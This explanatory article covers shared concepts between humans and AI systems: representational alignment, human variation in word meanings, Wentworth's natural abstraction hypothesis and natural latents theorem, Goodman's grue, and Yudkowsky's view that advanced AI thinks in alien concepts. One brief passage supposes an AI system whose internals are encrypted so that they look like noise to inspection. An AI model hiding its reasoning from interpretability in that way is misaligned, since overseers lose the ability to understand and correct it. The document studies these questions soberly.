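# Shared concepts between humans and AI systems, and the risks when their concepts differ

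## What a concept is and what it means to share one

A concept is a way of grouping cases that a mind or a model uses to predict, infer, decide or communicate. Someone with the concept of a bird can group a sparrow with a penguin, guess that an unfamiliar bird lays eggs, and tell a friend what flew past. Whether humans and artificial intelligence (AI) systems have the same concepts matters in practice because people direct these systems in ordinary words, and an instruction works only if the system applies those words to roughly the cases the speaker has in mind. Philosophers and psychologists studied the general problem of shared concepts long before AI researchers did, mostly using speakers of different languages or believers in rival scientific theories as examples.

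Suppose an eighty-year-old woman asks a navigation assistant for a safe walk home from the clinic. She means level paving, a light at the crossing, and people nearby in case she falls. The assistant scores streets by recorded crime, so it sends her down an empty lane of broken flagstones where nobody has ever reported a crime. Its data about the lane are correct, but she and the assistant differ over what counts as safe.

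Real systems come close to this. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most safety-aware routing tools weight streets by past crimes or crashes, so a street with no reported offences counts as safe whatever a pedestrian would meet there. Older walkers choose routes by other features, and *When Shortest Isn't Safest* (Ünal, Eisenhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists them, including uneven pavement, high kerbs, stairs without handrails, fast traffic and poor lighting. Researchers also disagree about what "safe" means. *Towards Better Driver Safety* (2020) cites routing studies in which a "safe" route avoids high-crime areas, others in which it avoids floods and hurricanes, and one in which it has suitable lane widths and lighting.

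### The terms

The *extension* of a concept is the set of cases to which it applies. The extensions of the woman's "safe" and the assistant's "safe" may agree on most streets but differ on the lane. A *conceptual scheme* is the full set of concepts with which a mind or community describes the world. AI researchers use the related term *ontology* for the kinds of things and properties a system uses to model the world. The assistant's ontology contains street segments, lengths and offence counts but not paving, so no request about paving can affect the route, however clearly the woman words it.

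A *representation* is the internal pattern of numbers a model uses to encode an input. A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model does not observe but uses to explain what it observes. For example, a model might use the danger of a street, which no sensor measures directly, to explain why robberies, smashed lamps and empty pavements tend to occur together. Some researchers in the debate about shared concepts treat concepts as latent variables, which makes it possible to prove things about them.

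Philosophers still disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main options: a mental representation, an ability (such as telling cats from non-cats and drawing inferences about them), or an abstract object of the kind some philosophers take word meanings to be. A definition by use, like the one above, can be compatible with all three. The distinction between concepts and *conceptions* matters more for what follows. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a concept refers to things in the world, while a thinker's conceptions are the stored information the thinker uses to sort those things and reason about them. A patient who mistakenly believes that arthritis occurs in muscles is still thinking about arthritis. Two people can therefore share a concept of something while holding different beliefs about it.

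### How a language model and a child acquire concepts

In the first and largest stage of training, a language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across trillions of words of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Words that appear in similar contexts come to have similar representations, and groupings such as animals or tools form without anyone labelling them. The model learns more than word associations. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the open model LLaMA3-70B descriptions of everyday objects and asked for the matching word. After 24 worked examples, it produced exactly the right word 89 per cent of the time. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on judgements of its output, which can shift how it applies words like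 "harmful" or "helpful".

Children learn words from far less language than language models do, but they also learn from other sources. By the age of three, a child has heard at most about 30 to 40 million words, according to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. Frank also found that children learn more from each additional stretch of speech than from the one before, whereas small language models trained on speech to children showed constant proportional returns. Children see and handle the things that words name. They also want things, and adults correct them. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) lists interaction with caregivers and corrective feedback among the signals that next-word prediction leaves out. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, concluded that the language systems of the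 time captured the similarity of words fairly well but tied meaning too weakly to perception, action and people's goals. Many current models also learn from images and act through software, so they differ less from children than the models of 2020 did, though they still learn in very different ways.

### Three senses of sharing

Two systems may share a concept in the sense that they *classify cases the same way*. If they call the same streets safe, their concepts have the same extension, at least among the streets anyone has checked. That is enough for many instructions, but the systems may still disagree about unchecked streets. Suppose one system classifies streets as safe when crime is low, and the other when the paving is good. They might agree throughout a city where low crime and good paving go together, then disagree in the next city, where they don't. Testing the systems only in the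 first city would not reveal the difference.

Two systems may instead have *the same internal organisation*, meaning that the concept has the same relations to other concepts in both. For example, "safe" might lie near "well lit" and "busy" and far from "deserted" in each system. Representational alignment is the measured similarity between the internal representations of two systems, human or artificial. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes a framework in which a researcher presents both systems with the same inputs, measures the internal state of each, and computes a score from the two sets of measurements. The systems could be a monkey and a human looking at the same photograph, or a human and a neural network. Their raw measurements have no common units, so a widespread method compares relations by checking whether inputs that lie close together in one system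 also lie close together in the other.

The remaining sense is *the possibility of translation*, which means that a mapping can recover one system's concept from the other's concepts. If the assistant had no category like the woman's "safe" but stored the paving, the lighting and the number of passers-by for every street, someone could write a rule in those terms that picks out her streets. No rule based on crime counts alone would work, because two streets with identical counts can have different paving.

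Agreement in one of these senses does not bring the others with it:

| Two systems | Same verdicts? | Same organisation? | Translation possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two walkers who compare streets in the same way, one with a stricter cut-off for "safe" | Not on borderline streets | Yes | Yes, by moving the cut-off |
| A router that uses crime records and one that uses photographs, in a city where their results coincide | Yes, in that city | No | For "safe", yes, but perhaps only in that city |
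| A walker with a single notion of "safe" and a router that stores paving, lighting and footfall but has no safety score | No, the router gives none | No | Yes, by a rule that combines the stored features |
| The woman of eighty and the router that has only crime counts | No | No | No |

As in the second row, different models can make exactly the same testable predictions yet have radically different internal structures. *Natural Latents* (2025) traces this general difficulty to the philosopher W. V. Quine.

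*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found something similar in 21 current language models, using tasks that psychologists had given to people. In one task, the models rated 751 nouns on dimensions such as emotion, morality and colour. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement and the estimated ceiling, based on how well people agree with one another, was about 0.87. In another task, the models listed whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and the researchers compared them with people on how often each noun drew sensory, emotional, social or purely verbal associations. No model scored above 0.38, against a human ceiling of about 0.97. The models relied too much on verbal associations and produced too few about feelings and inner states. A list of associations is still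 outward behaviour, so it gives only indirect evidence of internal organisation. But anyone who had run only the rating task would have concluded that the models' concepts were close to human ones.

### Kim's overlapping circles

Been Kim, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) at Google DeepMind, draws human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, H and M. The overlap contains the concepts that people and machines share, H − M contains those that only people have, and M − H contains those that only machines have.

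In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) introduced the picture with two people from different cultures. The Korean word *jeong* names a non-romantic affection, somewhere between liking and love, that only time can produce. Outsiders can understand it, but they have to learn a good deal about Korean life first. Kim expects the gap between people and machines to be wider, since they do not even share families or a wish to survive. Kim's example from M − H is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players can partly explain the move in hindsight but do not know how to generalise it. Kim places many of the unwelcome surprises in M − H too, and attributes some failures in interpretability to a tacit assumption that M equals H. One popular kind of tool marks the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision. Kim's group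 found that the markings looked virtually the same after the group scrambled the classifier's internal numbers and made its output random.

The clean borders of the circles are a simplification. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reproduce the diagram in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* and add that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would probably differ on careful inspection. Their example is a single unit in a language model that tracks whether a text is positive or negative in tone. Researchers named it the "sentiment neuron", though what it tracks probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. Where a concept belongs in the diagram also depends on what sharing means. The photograph-based and crime-based routers share the concept "safe" if sharing means reaching the same verdicts, but not if it means organising the concept in the same way. The case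 of *jeong* is about translation, and it is hopeful because patient explanation can move the concept into the overlap.

### People differ among themselves

Kim's H also varies from person to person. Parkinson and colleagues collected 3,669 ratings of 494 street photographs in the English town of Huddersfield, asking each participant to imagine standing there and rate how safe it felt from 1 to 5. In 73.8 per cent of cases, two people who had rated the same photograph differed by at least a point. The AI system tested had a correlation of only 0.26 with the average rating, but the raters disagreed so much that even a perfect predictor could not have exceeded about 0.74. Some of the variation follows a pattern. *Comparison between Idealized and Realized Accessibility Measures in GIScience* (2025) reports that perceived safety varies with gender and time of day. Models can reproduce part of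 this pattern when asked. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) had four models judge street images in the role of a man or a woman, and all four judged more places unsafe in the female role.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people share the concepts behind words plainer than "safe", using ten common animals and ten American politicians. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one target, such as "finch". Participants then saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals and chose which animal in each pair was more similar to the target, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They answered every question twice, to separate settled opinion from guessing, and each time estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

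People gave the same answer on both occasions 88 per cent of the time, while agreement between people averaged 50 per cent. Simple matching on a two-way choice cannot average much below half, so the lowest figure for any word, 33 per cent, must come from some stricter count, which makes the average hard to compare with chance. The researchers then sorted participants into groups with a statistical model that adds a group only where the answers justify it. They found 5 to 13 groups per animal and 9 to 19 per politician. They also estimated the number of groups in the wider population, using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The estimates ranged from about 5 to 50, depending on the word, and the researchers summarise the result as at least ten to thirty variants of even common nouns. The chance that two random people fell into the same group ranged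 from 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. Participants expected about two thirds of others to agree with them almost regardless of how many did, even on answers that hardly anyone else gave.

In a second experiment, a thousand people instead answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Similar numbers of groups emerged, 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

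What these findings show about *concepts* depends on the distinction between concepts and conceptions. People from different groups would presumably still point to the same bird if asked for the finch. Marti and colleagues measured similarity and features, which belong to internal organisation, and they concede that some participants may have understood a word like "graceful" differently. All the participants were in the United States, which if anything should make the study understate the variety. The safest reading is that people attach quite different information to common words but mostly don't notice, because they still agree about everyday cases. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who talk about an apple without difficulty, although one pictures a sweet red apple and the other a tart green one.

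No two people have identical concepts, so it is wrong to require them of an AI system and its user. Rane and colleagues propose that talking with a machine should work as well as talking with another person. By that standard, a mismatch between a user and a system matters if it is larger than the mismatch between two people, or harder for either side to detect and repair.

### Four views

Writers hold four main views about how closely the concepts of humans and AI systems will match. *Natural Latents* defends the convergence view, that different minds in the same world arrive at largely the same concepts by default. Others expect that a capable AI may come to rely on concepts foreign to ours, perhaps more so as it surpasses human ability. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a conceptual scheme that nobody could translate into ours makes no sense. Researchers on concept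 alignment, the effort to bring human and AI concepts into agreement, hold that people and machines have to build common concepts through interaction.

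## The view that minds in one world arrive at the same concepts

John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), has developed the convergence view furthest and calls it the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction in this sense is a summary of a thing that drops most of its detail and keeps what helps predict the rest of the world. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

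In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth divided the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the physical world has a broad class of abstractions on which many different kinds of mind will converge. The second is that humans mostly use those same abstractions. The third is that the abstractions come mainly from information that stays relevant at a distance, because very little information about one small region of the world reaches regions far away. Wentworth has proved a result of this kind, the telephone theorem, for worlds like ours in which things directly affect only their neighbours. According to the theorem, the only information that survives over a long enough distance is what every step passes on almost perfectly.

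The claim about distance matters because it explains agreement by something outside the mind. If the air between a tree and an observer removes all information about where the tree's molecules are, then no observer can recover it, whatever kind of brain or computer is looking.

### Babies and neural networks

Wentworth's favourite everyday evidence is how quickly children learn words. A baby who sees an apple once or twice while someone says "apple" soon learns what the word means. But a million-bit image can take 2^1,000,000 different forms, and a rule for sorting images into apples and non-apples must cover all of them, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. Each labelled example at best halves the number of remaining rules, so a learner with no preference among them would need around 2^1,000,000 examples. The baby must therefore favour a tiny number of groupings before hearing the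 word, and the parent must favour roughly the same ones, or the baby would attach the word to the wrong thing.

This shows that people start from similar preferences, but not whether those preferences reflect structure in the world or come from the kind of brain that all humans inherit. Frank's finding that children learn words faster as they go, while small language models do not, suggests that part of the advantage may come from the child, although those models had only words to learn from.

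Better evidence would come from minds built differently. *Natural Latents* points to artificial neural networks, in which researchers have found many representations that people can interpret. Engineers can also graft or merge separately trained networks and get a working model, which would be surprising if each network represented things in its own way. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis generalizes from such findings. But these networks learn from photographs and text that people produced, so they are not a random sample of possible minds either.

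### What it would mean for alignment

People care about trees, windows and trousers, and hardly ever about fluctuations in quantum fields. If an AI system also represents the world in terms of trees and windows, anyone trying to teach it human goals has far fewer possibilities to rule out. Researchers could also hope to find the concepts they are looking for inside a neural network, given good enough tools.

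Wentworth developed the most hopeful version of this view in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of a forest that tracked every molecule would contain all the information about its trees, but it would have no label for them. Anyone giving it an instruction about trees would first have to specify which arrangements of molecules count as trees. Neural networks trained on prediction, by contrast, often have a single unit, or a simple combination of units, that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that a real network can't pass all the low-level detail around, so it stores the summary that is useful elsewhere.

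If the same happens with human values, a network trained only to predict would contain a compact representation of what people value. If developers then trained it further on people's feedback, the easiest way to score well might be to use that representation. Wentworth gave about a 70 per cent chance that broad classes of predictive systems would contain such a representation, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that, if they did, further training would produce an aligned system. The second figure is low because the feedback has to be good enough to favour real human values, yet too noisy for the system to do better by modelling how people give feedback. Overall, he gave this path about a 10 per cent chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long run, so even on his view shared concepts would leave much of the alignment problem unsolved.

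His current plan, set out in *The Plan* (2025), depends less on luck. He proposes to understand abstraction well enough to find a suitable concept inside an AI system, then redirect the system's own search for good actions towards it. This requires the system to have such a concept, which is doubtful if a capable AI thinks largely in concepts foreign to humans, as the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects.

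### Alice and Bob

*Natural Latents*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, turns part of the hypothesis into a problem in probability. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same environment. Both models cover two observations, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of a gas or two batches of coin tosses. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, but they explain the observations with different latent variables, A for Alice and B for Bob.

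Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, but she wants a guarantee that translation is possible. This requires A to be a function of B, meaning that anyone who knew the value of B could work out the value of A. Whether she can have this guarantee depends on two conditions.

*Mediation* means that a latent explains all the dependence between the observations. For someone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

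P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A)

If a die has an unknown bias, a run of sixes is a reason to expect more sixes, but only because it is evidence about the bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about later rolls from earlier ones, so the bias mediates between them.

*Redundancy* means that each observation on its own is enough to determine the latent. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

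A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In a photograph of a red bicycle, any small patch of the frame reveals the colour, so the colour is redundant across the patches.

A latent that is both mediating and redundant is a *natural latent*. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that both their latents mediate. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of any mediating latent Bob might use if and only if hers is also redundant.

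### Why redundancy is enough, and why Alice needs it

If Alice's latent A is redundant, it can be computed from either observation, as f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂). These two values always agree in Alice's model, and because Bob makes the same predictions, they always agree in his. Bob's latent B is a mediator, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once B is fixed, and therefore f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, just as two separately tossed coins can always match only if both always land the same way up. So there is just one possible value of A for each value of B, which means A is a function of B. The intuition given in *Natural Latents* is that any information present in both observations must pass through any latent that explains their connection.

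The proof in the other direction relies on Bob being free to use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates trivially, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing X₁ again. Alice's guarantee has to cover every latent Bob might use, so A must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so A must be a function of X₂ as well. Together these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

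The theorem's guarantee also holds even if Bob stores X₁ whole, as raw data, without grouping cases together at all, because someone could compute Alice's latent from the stored data. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Bob has Alice's concept, or that the computation is easy. Wentworth acknowledges this gap in the AXRP interview, noting that a system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, so that what happens in between looks like noise.

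A natural latent is the smallest latent that mediates, because it can be recovered from any other mediating latent. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other latent that each observation fixes. Two natural latents over the same observations therefore carry exactly the same information. Wentworth and Lorell expect a system that predicts one thing from another through a narrow channel to settle on the smallest sufficient summary. They also expect a system that must work despite losing any single input to track whatever is redundant. Both pressures lead to natural latents where these exist. This argument about how training and evolution work is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

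### An example with three coins

Suppose three fair coin tosses have results S, U and V, each of which gives one bit of information. The first observation consists of S and U, and the second consists of S and V. Alice's latent is S. It mediates because, once she knows S, only U and V are left to learn, and they come from separate tosses. It is redundant because it appears in both observations. S is therefore a natural latent, and Alice can recover it from any mediating latent of Bob's.

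| Bob's latent | Does it mediate? | How to recover S from it |
|---|---|---|
| S | Yes | It is S |
| The first observation (S and U) | Yes | Ignore U |
| The second observation (S and V) | Yes | Ignore V |
| U, plus a note of whether U and S match | Yes | Take U, and reverse it if the note is "no match" |
| U alone | No, so the theorem excludes it | Impossible |

In the fourth row, Bob never stores S itself. He divides up the situation differently from Alice, but her division can be recovered from his.

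Now suppose Alice had used S and U together as her latent. It would still mediate, but including the superfluous U would remove the guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's. If Bob used the second observation as his latent, he would have no information about U. If he used the first, her latent would still be a function of his. Redundancy is therefore necessary to guarantee translation, though particular translations can succeed without it.

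Small errors do more damage than one might expect. Let the second observation contain an unreliable copy of S, wrong 10 per cent of the time. Someone who sees only that observation can guess S correctly nine times out of ten. The standard measure of the remaining uncertainty is

H(S | X₂) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

About 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so if Bob uses the second observation as his latent, he can't recover S with certainty. The exact guarantee therefore fails, and Alice can't fix this by choosing a different latent. An exact natural latent requires some function of the first observation that always equals some function of the second. With occasional copying errors, only constant functions always match, and a constant can't explain the correlation between the observations.

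Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of the theorem that tolerates error. If mediation is exact and each observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits. When ε is 0.47, the bound is 0.94 bits, which guarantees little because the variable has only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. In this example, the true limit is 0.47 bits, because the first observation still reveals S perfectly.

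More data can fix much of this. If the second observation contained three independent copies of S, each wrong 10 per cent of the time, only about 0.14 bits of uncertainty would remain. In a larger example from *Natural Latents*, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes which side came up more often, then tosses it another thousand times. The second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, nearly all of it from the rare cases in which the coin is close to fair. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

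### Temperature

The standard physical example is two chunks of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The chunks are far apart, and each is small compared with the container but contains a great many molecules. Either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk doesn't help predict the detailed state of the other, so the temperature also mediates between them.

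*The Plan* explains why this should hold for any observer. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. Nobody can measure the starting state perfectly, so the only useful information soon left is what the collisions conserve: the total energy (from which the temperature follows), the number of molecules and the volume. Wentworth stresses that this is "a property of the physical gas" and would be the same for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. Even someone who cared only about where one particular molecule would be in a minute couldn't predict its position any better, because the information needed would be gone.

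Gases are an unusually easy case because they are uniform and physicists already have a mature theory of them. Most things people talk about are less tidy, so how far the result extends depends on the theorem's assumptions.

### Where the assumptions bind

The proof requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the two observations, though they can disagree about everything else. This requirement is a problem for very capable AI systems, which are useful partly because they can predict what people can't. Suppose Alice believes that both observations always contain the same S, while Bob has noticed that the second copy is sometimes wrong. Under Bob's beliefs, the two observations have no bit in common, so the proof no longer works. The navigation assistant in the opening example has a more basic version of the problem, since it and the woman of eighty don't even share the observations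 her concept comes from.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the assumption to science. Where an old theory predicted correctly, its natural latents will carry over into any new theory that fully explains the same connections. This would explain why Newtonian gravity survives as a special case of general relativity. The argument does not cover concepts whose predictions turned out to be wrong.

The agents must also *divide the data in the same way*. The coin example has four recorded results: two copies of S, plus U and V. Suppose Bob puts both copies of S into one observation and leaves U and V for the other. The two observations are now independent, and S is no longer a natural latent. Separation in space or time is an obvious way to divide physical data, and Wentworth and Lorell have it in mind in *Natural Latents*, although the mathematics doesn't require it. The size of the pieces also matters.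 A single atom gives no clue that it came from a dog, but a tuft of fur does. Wentworth and Lorell note that their error bounds are poor when a thousand die rolls are treated separately and much better when the rolls are grouped into two batches of five hundred.

A natural latent may also not exist. An exact one exists only if some function of one observation always equals some function of the other, and the two observations are independent once the value of that function is known. Real data rarely meet this condition. *Natural Latents* accepts that the interesting cases are nearly always approximate, but doesn't estimate how many human concepts come close enough. Concepts that depend on how parts are arranged are especially difficult to fit to this condition. For example, neither half of a torn banknote reveals on its own whether the two halves match.

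Wentworth presents the theory as unfinished. In *The Plan*, he writes that natural latents explain a good deal about what information a mind needs to pass around, but much less about how it would represent that information, and little about the laws that connect one high-level variable with another. He also writes that it is still a wide-open question how the structure of an environment ends up inside a trained network. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole area has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

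### Observers with other senses and other purposes

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis more broadly. It claims that when systems converge on the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike.

If two systems watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and one through a black-and-white camera, only the first will form the concept "blue". Someone who has lived on a remote island without electronics will have no concept of a laptop. A tarantula will never acquire the concept of Bulgaria, however much information about the country it is exposed to, because it doesn't have the brain for it. Defenders of the hypothesis would probably dismiss each of these cases because the systems differed in their senses, surroundings or capacity. The essay objects that after enough such exceptions, the hypothesis is reduced to the claim that identical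 systems form identical abstractions.

Its most careful example isolates the effect of goals. Two programs play a game on a six-by-six board of black and white squares. They get the same view of the board, have the same abilities, and are under the same pressure to keep their code short. One program scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. The first will probably develop the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle", and neither pair is useful to the other program.

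Wentworth replied in the comments, conceding less than the essay had predicted. He agreed that the systems must live in mostly the same environment, but denied that they need similar senses, because capable systems make up for what their senses lack. For example, humans can't see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once people had the instruments and the physics. He also denied that the systems need similar goals. He wrote that the hypothesis would be falsified in one of the clearest ways if systems with different goals and constraints failed to converge, provided that their goals rewarded general-purpose ability and that they had acquired it.

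This reply rests on Wentworth's claim that a system has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly without enormous amounts of computation. A system could get correct answers without abstractions, for example by simulating everything at the level of quantum physics, but this would take far too much computation. It could also use bad abstractions, which take little computation but give wrong answers. Wentworth also holds that any environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weaker systems use different parts of the set, depending on their senses and goals, while highly capable systems can use nearly all of it.

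This deals well with the cameras and the island, but less well with the board game. Another commenter pointed out that the categories "top half" and "rim" come from the scoring rules, not from the board. The theory of natural latents supports this, because the board starts in a random configuration, so its squares are independent and have nothing in common to summarise. If both programs played on the same board, each would have reason to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. That reply is fair, but it concedes that some useful concepts exist only because of what an agent wants, and that another agent will acquire them only if it has some reason to model the first.

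Wentworth explains full generality partly as the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions. If that were the definition, it would be trivially true that fully general systems share them. The hypothesis can be tested empirically only if researchers measure capability in some other way and then check which concepts the capable systems use. The claim that the set of natural abstractions is discrete is easier to test, because it predicts that systems won't spread out along a continuum of slightly different concepts. Alex Altair also suggested varying a system's goals and measuring how much its abstractions change. Under this proposal, small changes in goals should barely affect the abstractions, and only enormous ones should change them greatly.

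### Could "harm" or "fair" qualify?

Wentworth makes a weaker and a stronger claim about values. In the AXRP interview, he makes the weaker claim that the *things* people care about tend to be natural abstractions. *Alignment By Default* suggests the stronger one, that values themselves are part of the natural abstraction "human", much as branching patterns are part of "tree". The weaker claim could be true even if the stronger one is false, since an AI might share our concept of a person but have no compact concept of what we owe one another. A reader of *The Plan* similarly objected that concepts such as love and humour depend on the architecture of the mind that has them, so they may come naturally to humans but not to AI systems.

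A word can have vague borders and still name a shared concept. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Wentworth about whales, which people used to call fish. Wentworth replied that words name clusters of similar things. A whale lies at the edge of the fish cluster and also belongs with the mammals, but there can still be definite answers about what fish are typically like and how they vary. He sees it as a warning sign when people are thoroughly confused whenever they use a word with each other, because no two of them have quite the same concept. Arguments about fairness can look like that, though people may also share the concept and disagree about what satisfies it.

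Bodily injury, one part of the concept of harm, might be an approximate natural latent. A broken leg shows up in an X-ray, a limp and a hospital bill, and the fracture explains why these go together. But people also count it as harm when a patient loses the chance of a cure because a doctor delayed. That judgement depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. No record of actual events contains that comparison, and people often disagree about which alternative to use.

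"Fair" is a harder case for the theory. When two people divide a sum of money, whether the division is fair depends on both shares, and usually on who did the work. Like the match between two halves of a banknote, fairness can't be judged from one part alone. Perhaps fairness is also partly a formal idea, such as treating like cases alike. If so, the theory may not apply, since Wentworth says it cannot yet handle mathematical abstractions at all.

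Dividing the data differently, into two batches of five hundred verdicts about fairness from the same community, gives a better result. Each batch should reveal roughly the same standard, much as each batch of rolls reveals the bias of a die. That standard could be an approximate natural latent, and an AI that predicted the community's verdicts as well as its own members do would have the information needed to recover it. But another community's verdicts might yield a different standard. Each community's standard would also be an average. The people who rated street photographs in Huddersfield usually disagreed, so one person's rating is a poor guide to the next person's. A large group's average would be far more stable, but a route based on it might still take the woman of eighty down a street she would never have chosen.

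## The view that a capable AI may use concepts foreign to ours

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the same observations can fit two sets of concepts equally well, even though the two sets lead to opposite predictions. This is a reason to doubt the convergence view, according to which the structure of the world determines which groupings a capable mind ends up with.

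### Grue

Suppose a geologist examines a thousand emeralds, finds that they are all green, and concludes that all emeralds are green. Each stone seems to support the conclusion. The lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explain the word "grue", which Goodman invented to challenge this reasoning. An object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it before then. If that time is midnight tonight, the thousand emeralds are all grue as well as green, so they also seem to support the conclusion that all emeralds are grue. But if that is true, the first new emerald found tomorrow will be blue. No stone has to change colour, because "grue" groups green things already seen with blue things not yet seen.

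Goodman argued that the definition of "grue" has to mention a time only because we start from the words "green" and "blue". He paired "grue" with *bleen*, a word for things that are blue and observed before midnight, or green and not observed by then. Someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before midnight, otherwise bleen", and would think "green" was the artificial word because its definition mentions a time. *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (Broadview Press, 2011) concludes that how we think and talk partly determines which generalisations we take our experience to support.

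An AI system's training examples are like the emeralds seen before midnight, since agreement on all of them doesn't guarantee agreement on later cases.

However, Goodman's puzzle is about what observations support, not which concepts a real learner will form. Nobody expects emeralds to be blue tomorrow. Wentworth could reply that "green" is the more efficient summary for any mind that has to predict the world with limited computation. The puzzle, like the example of the baby and the apple, therefore shows that learners must share preferences among groupings, as well as data, to agree on concepts. Anyone who expects an AI to have foreign concepts still has to explain why its preferences among groupings would differ from ours.

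### Yudkowsky's two versions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the view bluntly in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He writes that an AI lacks "thoughts built up from the same concepts you use" and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He says the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would probably not translate well into human thinking even if researchers could see past the numbers that make up its parameters.

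In another item on the list, Yudkowsky argues that a system can't learn to think as people do merely by imitating what they write, because "words only trace our real thoughts" and the processes underneath appear in no dataset. A system might predict text well enough to get around this limit, but he thinks it would then contain some intelligence that figures people out from the outside rather than thinking like them.

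In a 2024 comment on a post by Wentworth, Yudkowsky distinguished between kinds of concepts. He said it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement between AI and human concepts when they concern what an agent can do with things, and least when their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example of the last kind is "easy to understand", which depends on how much effort a human brain needs to understand a subject, though people talk as if easiness were a property of the subject itself. An AI might have nothing corresponding to effort, and might instead sort problems by how well seven kinds of method work on them. He allowed, however, that "easy to understand" may be general enough for some translation to exist.

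Yudkowsky counts human values among these "heavily reflective concepts", along with corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Wentworth gave two illustrations in the same discussion: much of what people value is their own emotional states, such as delight or the absence of pain, and people also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot built to minimise the amount of blue in the universe has a goal that barely refers to the robot itself.

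The 2024 version is more persuasive. It explains why a mind might share our concepts of physics and still lack the concepts that matter most for alignment. It also fits the evidence better, since the interpretable representations in today's neural networks count against the claim that nothing inside an AI would translate well. Another commenter, Martin Randall, noticed how much the two versions differ and wondered whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind. The blunt wording was still in the MIRI version after the 2025 update.

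Lucius Bushnaq made the best reply to the 2024 version. He wrote that human values do depend on what goes on inside people, but so does human behaviour, so a system that needs to predict people has reason to represent their values fairly explicitly. A critic objected that what people pursue often differs from the values they profess. Bushnaq answered that a good predictor would represent the professed values too, because people use them to understand themselves. His reply weakens the inference that a concept is foreign to an AI because it depends on the human mind, at least for an AI that devotes much of its effort to predicting people.

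### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky differ

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the post that drew these comments, Wentworth looks for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would lead him to Yudkowsky's conclusions. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the hypothesis were false, Wentworth would find a 99 per cent probability of doom reasonable.

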